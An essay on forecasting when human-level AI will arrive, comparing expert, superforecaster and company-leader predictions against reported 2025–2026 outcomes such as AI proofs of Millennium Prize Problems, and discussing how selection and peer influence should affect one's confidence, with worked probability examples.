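In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert estimate of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All types of experts, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

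About a year later, AI had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI also released a version of the proof that anyone can check by computer and said it would not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-readable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

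LEAP's question may still be open, though. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it resolves as "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people would probably not have produced it without AI. Without such a report, the question resolves as "no".

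The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute won't award the prize for a computer check alone. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. LEAP's question doesn't require anyone to win the prize, so the Forecasting Research Institute could treat this as a report that a solution exists, or it could wait, since the first deadline doesn't pass until the end of 2027. Whatever it decides, AI has done what most readers would take the question to mean.

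Some of the panelists who gave low odds pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before paying the prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Their forecasts may therefore have reflected the prize rules more than doubt about AI.

Other forecasting questions on the same subject have different conditions. Metaculus (2024) has forecasters predict when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium Prize Problem *and* a journal will publish the proof, so a proof by a mathematician working with Claude wouldn't count. In June 2026, the median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is about who will solve the next problem, not when. Metaculus users gave AI a 38% chance in November 2025, which is compatible with LEAP's 10% by 2027.

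The two proofs favour the people who gave higher odds, but they don't show that LEAP's experts were unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance do happen. A single event makes someone who gave it a 50% chance five times more credible than before, relative to someone who gave it 10%. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and they were spread across the professions, so this result doesn't single out any profession as better informed.

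### A survey full of people with early dates

The 2025 AI Digest survey is the nearest thing to a direct test of people who expect human-level AI soon. Its 421 participants forecast how AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results. If such people are prone to expect too much too soon, they should have overestimated what AI would do that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

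| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real programming tasks) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
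| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Overall, the group's forecasts for 2025 were not too high. They were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. The clearest overestimate was of public concern about AI.

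Epoch AI also compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups' forecasts for the next year were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from around −6 to 2, with a mean of −0.014 for people with earlier timelines and 0.059 for people with later ones. A gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time even if there were no real difference in accuracy, so expecting HLMI soon did not clearly help or hurt people's forecasts.

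However, the comparison leaves out most of the people who disagree with the early dates. Participants came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040. So about four in five of the half with later timelines still expected it between 2030 and 2040, and the survey can't show how someone who expected HLMI in 2080 would have done. Most participants with experience in AI had five years or less, so the results don't describe senior researchers either.

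Some members of the AI Futures Project, whose timelines are among the earliest, did well. The AI Futures Project reports that, of the staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, which puts all three in the top tenth. Only a third of participants, including Kokotajlo, answered before OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores. Their colleague Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, and so stayed anonymous.

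Compared with other participants, these three did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, where change was slower. This suggests that they knew more and were not simply guessing high on everything. But each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress, which was SWE-Bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. The three therefore seem to have had both better information and a mild bias toward early dates.

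Their success also covers only one year and about seven measures. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, which involves huge amounts of code and many things happening at once. Forecasting a score on such a test is easier than forecasting when AI will replace the researchers, which is the question on which the AI Futures Project differs most from everyone else.

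### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have published few predictions that anyone can score. One whose deadline has passed is Elon Musk's claim that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person by the end of 2025. By any ordinary reading, that was too early, because the best model at that point still failed about a fifth of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, all of which human programmers had already solved.

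Demis Hassabis did much better on a narrower claim. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. A rival company produced the solution in September 2026, two months after his latest date of July. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Panelists on LEAP cited both statements, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who gave low odds generally ignored Hassabis's or dismissed it as corporate talk. They had good reason to suspect his motive, but he had seen work that they hadn't.

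Dario Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 won't pass for another year, and Sam Altman's won't pass for another two. Altman has also said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which is too vague to be proved wrong. LEAP's experts gave even odds that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each have reached $10 billion. That is a much higher bar than Altman's, so someone could consistently give it even odds and still agree with him.

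80,000 Hours concludes that company leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress. Selection affects that record too. Investors have given billions of dollars to people who bet on rapid progress just before it happened, while someone who made the same bet in 1985 doesn't run a leading AI company today. Looking only at the people who turned out to be right makes us overestimate how good such people are at forecasting, even if some of them did have better foresight than everyone else.

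### The revisions of November 2026

Several outsiders moved towards the early dates in November 2026. Croxton reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. We would expect such changes if the early-dated groups were better informed and their evidence was reaching others. But imitation could also explain them, since both came within ten days of the AI Futures Project's own update.

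There was certainly new evidence. Patel gave AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason, and didn't have to take that progress on anyone's authority, because computers had checked many of the proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November, after all of these revisions, so it could not have caused them. It gave a little support to people who had already concluded that AI was advancing unusually fast in mathematics.

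Extrapolating from mathematics to AI research is more a matter of opinion, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while finding out whether a research direction was good may take months. Larsen helped Patel, so Patel's view of this extrapolation may not be independent of the AI Futures Project's. Erdil heard the case for early dates directly from Kokotajlo and kept a median of 2040.

Counting both the evidence and other people's reactions to it can exaggerate the change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path, where it had a 40% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and a 70% chance that it is on a slow path, where it had a 5% chance. Once AI solves one, the probability of the fast path rises to

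(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 77%.

The forecaster then hears that two respected people have changed their minds because of the same proof. If the forecaster doubles the odds for each of them, the probability rises to 93%. The extra 16 percentage points come from counting one proof three times.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had in the 2022 tournament. Their average rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between the two groups.

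By spring 2026 the median superforecaster also expected AGI three years sooner than the median expert. Superforecasters are chosen for their record on geopolitics, not for enthusiasm about AI, so their slightly earlier dates make it hard to attribute the experts' dates to entry selection. Superforecasters read the same news as everyone else and may listen to the same people, but they had been slower than the experts to expect rapid progress and appear to have learned from their mistakes.

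Revisions haven't all been towards earlier dates, though we might expect them to be if opinion were simply spreading from the early-dated groups. Metaculus has a question on general AI, including some robotics, that attracts people with an unusual interest in the subject. 80,000 Hours notes that their median date was 50 years away in 2020, and that by February 2026 it was 2033. But over the last year of that period it had moved two years later.

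### The inference of 2015

AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that predictions of human-level AI were probably decades too early. The median dates in its dataset were 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can say that this was wrong. The AGI researchers' date will prove at least twenty years too early only if human-level AI arrives in 2053 or later, and the other AI researchers' date only if it arrives in 2071 or later. LEAP's median answers from spring 2026 imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If those answers are right, the AGI researchers' date was more likely than not well over a decade too early, but the other AI researchers' date was probably not twenty years too early. The AI Futures Project's dates imply that even the AGI researchers' date was too late.

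The resolved forecasts are a reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, though it is unclear by how much. LEAP's experts and people like them have mostly expected too little of AI in the last few years. But most of these misses share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so a dozen of them are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones would be. Progress in physical tasks such as laundry was slower than researchers had expected in 2016, and human-level AI could still be decades away if the definition includes such tasks. On balance, it now looks unlikely that AI researchers as a whole were decades too early, but it remains quite possible that the AGI researchers were off by a decade or more.

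AI Impacts could still have been right that optimists enter the field, even if people in the field made the more accurate forecasts. In the worked example, people in the field expected human-level AI in 34 years, and people who stayed out would have expected it in about 42, given the same experience. If it then arrived after 20 years, selection would have made the first group's forecast both earlier and more accurate, missing by 14 years instead of about 22. The bias towards early dates would have partly offset an error towards late dates that both groups shared.

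This seems to be roughly what happened with the forecasts that have come due. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On the Millennium problems, computer scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and the public all gave similarly low odds. Differences between the people who go into economics and those who go into computer science can't explain an error that both groups made. All the groups may have put too much weight on the slow progress of earlier decades, or been reluctant to forecast anything dramatic. Selection by job may have shifted some of their answers a little, but it was not the main source of error, and moving the experts' AI forecasts later to correct for it would have made them less accurate.

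## How to adjust an opinion that one's colleagues share

An engineer at an AI company expects human-level AI before 2035, and so does nearly everyone else in the office. After reading about selection and influence, the engineer might reason as follows:

1. I expect human-level AI before 2035.
2. Most people in a job like mine would expect that whether or not it was true.
3. The fact that I expect it is therefore weak evidence that it is true.
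4. I should therefore move towards the forecasts of people who reached their jobs through different filters.

The argument can support adjusting an opinion in either direction. An academic whose whole department expects nothing before 2070 could use it to justify an earlier date, and an AI safety researcher could use it to justify a lower estimate of risk.

### Cohen's choice of graduate school

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar doubt about a belief with no practical stakes. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers relied heavily on a distinction between statements that are true just because of what the words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. At Harvard, W. V. Quine argued that there was no such distinction. Cohen studied Quine's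 arguments carefully and decided that they failed. But Cohen (2000) later observed in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that most people of his generation who studied philosophy at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion, and he couldn't believe that this was an accident. In some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

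Cohen had grounds for his belief, and it had survived honest reflection. But the Harvard students had grounds too, and he could find nothing that made his better. He thought it undeniable that you have good reason to prefer your view to a rival one only if you can justifiably think your grounds are better. That seems to make many ordinary convictions irrational, including most people's religion and politics. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he couldn't easily see what was wrong with it.

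Insiders might reply that they know a deeper case for their view than outsiders do. Cohen rejects this reply because the other side can say the same. Though Oxford may have taught a better defence of the distinction, Harvard presumably taught a better attack on it. The engineer, who finds most critics of early dates superficial, should expect those critics to find the engineer superficial too.

Cohen allows an exception for beliefs backed by overwhelming evidence. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round would probably believe it was flat if flat-earthers had raised them, but this needn't trouble them, because they can point to such evidence. The exception doesn't cover AI timelines, because nobody has evidence that strong about when human-level AI will arrive.

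### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Cohen worries that he would have believed something else if he had gone to Harvard. The engineer's argument depends on a different claim, that people in the job would expect AI before 2035 *even if it weren't coming by then*. A belief can depend entirely on someone's training and still respond to the truth, as long as the training responds to it too. For example, most doctors believe that germs cause disease because their teachers told them so, and they might believe something else if they had trained in 1800. But medical schools teach it because of the evidence, and would probably stop if the evidence changed.

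*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) starts with a case where the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it: someone believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, if the engineer expects AI soon because the job gave access to impressive unreleased systems, then "you only believe that because of where you work" is true but doesn't count against the belief.

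Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses causes of a belief that don't bear on whether it is true. According to Vavova, White argues that such causes are worrying only because they draw attention to disagreement. On White's view, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent, well-informed graduate students at Harvard think he is wrong, or would think so if there were any. Vavova disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would be left to disagree, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would still have a reason to doubt the belief.

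Experts in different fields can make the same error when forecasting AI. A computer scientist on the LEAP panel who compared forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems with an economist would have found that they agreed, but both would have been too cautious.

To separate harmless causes from harmful ones, Vavova imagines an experiment. You read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, find them convincing, and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants first watched a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data a particular way, and that all of them were convinced. They can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that the data are obviously good, so you must have been lucky and seen the video without the cues.

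Suppose the data were equally likely to be good or bad, and that people who saw no cues always judge correctly. If the data are good, you were certain to end up convinced that they are. If they are bad, you had a 50% chance of being convinced, because half the participants saw the cues. Given that you are convinced, the probability that the data are good is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. This is well short of certainty, but higher than the initial 50%.

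Vavova's rule is to revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. For example, the engineer can't use the belief that AI is coming before 2035 to conclude that an economist who denies it is a poor judge. The engineer has to assess the economist on other grounds, such as past forecasts or knowledge of the technology. Vavova credits David Christensen and Adam Elga with similar rules in work on peer disagreement, the study of what to do when someone about as capable and well informed as you disagrees with you.

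By this rule, Cohen should lose some confidence in his view. He thought Harvard and Oxford trained philosophers equally well, so the students at one of them were mistaken, and that school could as easily have been Oxford. But if Quine had been very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, Cohen would have had some reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma. He could then have kept his view.

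A stricter rule would require people to give up any belief unless they could independently show that they were reliable. White is suspicious of this rule because people would have to give up nearly all their beliefs, and Vavova agrees that it is too demanding. So the engineer doesn't have to prove that AI company staff are good forecasters before holding an opinion.

The engineer has independent reasons both to doubt and to trust the 2035 date. The engineer may own shares whose value depends on AI's success, may have been enthusiastic about AI before applying, and may have first heard the date from a colleague. But the engineer may also have watched several generations of models improve before anyone outside the company saw them. None of these facts depends on the argument for 2035, so the engineer can use all of them.

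Someone could also reply that 2035 and 2060 are both reasonable readings of the same evidence. Permissivism, the general view that the same evidence can reasonably support different opinions, is plausible for a subject this uncertain. But Vavova points out that people can't use it to defend an opinion they reached by breaking their own standards of reasoning. An engineer who normally checks trends carefully, but accepted this one because the whole team did, still has reason to worry about that opinion.

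### How much one member's opinion is worth

Even if most people in the engineer's job would expect AI soon whether or not it was coming, their opinions could still carry some information. The amount depends on what share of them would expect AI soon if it were coming soon, and what share would if it weren't.

Suppose these are 90% and 70%. A stranger who starts with even odds, and learns only that one member of the profession expects AI soon, should raise the probability to

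0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

Now take a more sceptical profession where the figures are 50% and 10%. One member's opinion raises the probability to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%.

The ratio of the two figures is what counts, and it is about 1.3 in the first profession and 5 in the second. This is why a worried safety researcher or an enthusiastic engineer tends to convince outsiders less than a converted sceptic does.

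A person whose colleagues nearly all agree should listen most carefully to those who don't, because their opinions are more informative. In the first profession, 10% of people would not expect AI soon if it were coming, compared with 30% if it weren't. Hearing from one of them should therefore lower the stranger's probability from 50% to 25%, whereas hearing from a believer should raise it by only 6 points. In the second profession, hearing from a member who doesn't expect AI soon should lower it only to 36%.

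The stranger might hear from one member of each profession, each of whom reached a view independently. If the first expects AI soon and the second doubts it, the probability is about 42%. If both expect AI soon, the probability rises to 87%.

Surveys can supply only one of the two figures. Of the Anthropic staff who answered Sacher and colleagues' survey, 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If they are right, that gives us one figure, but the survey doesn't measure how many would have expected the discovery even if progress had been about to stall. If 80% would have, one employee's opinion raises a 50% probability of the discovery only to 53%. If 9% would have, the same opinion raises it to 91%.

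How a group responds to news gives some indirect evidence about the missing figure. A group that moves its predicted dates later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one is probably responding to what happens. It is a bad sign if the group has held the same view through years of very different news, or if nobody in it can name a result that would change that view.

### Philosophers of religion

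Academic philosophy offers a well-documented case of specialists who disagree with their wider profession. Feser (2009), in *Trust experts*, gives these results from that year's PhilPapers survey, which asked academic philosophers whether they accepted or leaned towards theism or atheism:

| Group | Theism | Atheism | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.6% | 72.8% | 12.5% |
| Specialists in philosophy of religion | 72.3% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
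| Specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy | 29.4% | 41.1% | 29.4% |

Philosophers of religion know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do. Their view deserves a lot of weight if the arguments persuaded them, but much less if they specialised because they already believed.

There were 0.2 theists for every atheist among all respondents, but 3.8 among the specialists. If nobody's beliefs changed after they specialised, theists would have to be about 19 times as likely as atheists to choose the field. If people instead entered the field with the same mix of beliefs as the whole profession, about three quarters of the atheists among them would have had to give up their atheism.

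Selection probably explains most of the nineteenfold difference, because few atheists want to spend a career studying a being they think doesn't exist. Some people may well have changed their minds, but conversion on that scale seems much less likely, since atheists would surely have noticed if most of their colleagues who studied religion came to believe in God. The percentages also fit a group of only 47 specialists, so they are fairly imprecise.

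De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion what had led them to specialise and whether their religious beliefs had changed, especially since they became philosophers. She answers "a definite yes" to whether factors such as upbringing influence their philosophical views. Upbringing comes before a career, so this fits the explanation that belief often came first. She recruited participants through a mailing list and blogs and relied on their own accounts. She expects those accounts to understate such influences, because people don't notice all of them and philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

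She also cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more highly than others did, and atheists did the same for arguments against it. People who know the arguments well may still not assess them neutrally.

In the 2020 survey, 67% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards atheism. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think* argues that it is too quick to infer from this that the case for belief in God is weak. People who already doubt religion may be more attracted to academic philosophy, which would make the wider profession a selected group too. The most informative specialists would be those whose beliefs changed, in either direction, after they entered the field. Similarly, someone who wants to learn from AI safety researchers should look for those who became much more or much less worried after several years of work, and ask them why.

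Entry selection can't explain every gap of this kind. Newcomb's problem involves a very reliable predictor that has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. According to *2020 PhilPapers survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 73% of 48 decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 39% of 1,071 philosophers overall. The post's writer thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong". Few people have a view on the problem before they study it, so decision theorists probably acquired theirs through training. They may have come to understand the problem better, or they may have learned the same mistake from the same teachers.

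### Discounting bias without discarding expertise

The main objection to the engineer's self-doubt is that the engineer has much more evidence than their own expectation of AI before 2035. The 56% figure is right for a stranger who knows only that someone in the profession holds this opinion. The engineer can look at the trend in AI's abilities, check how much computing power the next model will use, and consider whether the usual counterarguments work. An engineer who has done this should base the forecast on the findings, and should not count their own belief in the result as further evidence.

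Discounting every belief that training has affected would also be a serious mistake. A radiologist sees a tumour where other people see a grey smudge. Without medical school the radiologist would have seen a smudge too, but nobody would want the radiologist to move halfway towards a passer-by's opinion. Experts learned most of what they know through the kind of process that, according to the self-doubt argument, should make them doubt their beliefs.

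I think this objection defeats the argument as the engineer stated it, but the reason for doubt remains. Training and colleagues can affect how someone weighs arguments as well as which conclusion they reach, as the participant with the puppy discovered. A radiologist soon learns from biopsies whether the smudges were tumours. The engineer gets similarly quick feedback on whether code works, but none on whether human-level AI will arrive before 2035. So the engineer's technical judgements need little correction, but the 2035 date needs much more.

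This also helps with the last step, moving towards the opinions of people who came through different filters. Different filters aren't necessarily better, so this move makes sense only if there is independent reason to think these people judge the question about as well as the engineer's colleagues do. Vavova adds that people who don't know how an influence has affected them may be unable to correct for it, and that the right correction could be up, down or none.

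Sometimes it is better to investigate an opinion than to revise it. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. The worry is then a reason to test the belief. Most people with a forecast like the engineer's are probably in this position.

### What a forecaster can do about it

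The engineer could keep two forecasts: an independent impression based on the arguments alone, say 2033, and a final view that also gives weight to what other people believe, say 2038. The engineer would use the final view to make decisions, but would tell colleagues the independent impression so that they don't count anyone's opinion twice. However, the two forecasts "bleed into each other over time", according to a reply to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. The independent impression also depends on which arguments the engineer has heard, and it still includes any optimism that drew the engineer into the field, so keeping two forecasts doesn't correct for entry selection.

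Naming the people one defers to is easier. The forum post suggests saying that you defer to someone because they seem to have thought about the subject most, or that you have no view of your own and don't know whom to trust. One reader credited Matthew Barnett with moving them towards later dates and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, with moving them towards earlier ones, which lets a listener see where the forecast came from. Adding how far each person moved the forecast would help, because readers of the post disagreed about whether "deferring" means adopting someone's probability or only shifting towards it. But many people can't say where their forecast came from. A reader who had spent a year asking often got no answer, or was told only that lots of people were saying it. Listeners can use the names to see which opinions overlap, but not to judge whether the people named are right.

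Consulting people in other professions can reduce errors that colleagues share. If the engineer's forecast is typically wrong by *a* years and the outsider's by *b* years, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the outsider a weight of

a² / (a² + b²).

An outsider's forecast can deserve substantial weight, though less than half. Suppose the engineer says 2033 and is typically wrong by 10 years, while a historian of technology says 2050 and is typically wrong by 15. The historian gets a weight of 100/325, or 31%, and the combined forecast is about 2038. If the historian were typically wrong by 20 years, it would be about 2036.

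Nobody knows these typical errors for human-level AI, so the engineer has to guess them and may favour the office. People also tend to consult outsiders they like, who often agree with them. It would be better to choose outsiders before knowing their forecasts. A different job title doesn't guarantee a different view, as LEAP's computer scientists and economists showed. One reply to the forum post lists fields that people interested in AI timelines tend to ignore, including cognitive science, electrical engineering and the history of technology.

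A scored record is the only one of these remedies that tests a forecaster against events. The engineer writes down probabilities for questions that will be settled within a year or so, such as whether a model will pass a certain test, and scores them later. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

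Small biases take a long time to detect. Suppose the engineer gives 70% to events that happen 60% of the time. The gap would be twice the typical random error only after about a hundred such forecasts, or more if one surprise affected many of them at once. Good short-term scores also don't show that someone's long-range date is right. Still, if the engineer's one-year forecasts keep turning out too high, they reveal an error that talking with colleagues would not have.

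Finally, the engineer could hold a wide range of dates. Suppose the engineer gives AGI a 50% chance by 2033 and an 80% chance by 2039. The LEAP experts' median answers imply about 20% by 2039. If the engineer gives each view half the weight, the chance by 2039 is (80% + 20%) / 2, or 50%. The engineer's median moves from 2033 to 2039, but there is still at least a 25% chance by 2033. A single compromise date would leave out that chance, which could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to start a six-year degree.

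Giving each view half the weight is still a judgement, and the engineer's colleagues may have influenced that too. A wide range can also become a way of never being wrong, since almost nothing that happens next year would count against a forecast of "between 2028 and 2100". Someone who gives such a range needs to state in advance which results would make them shift probability towards one end.
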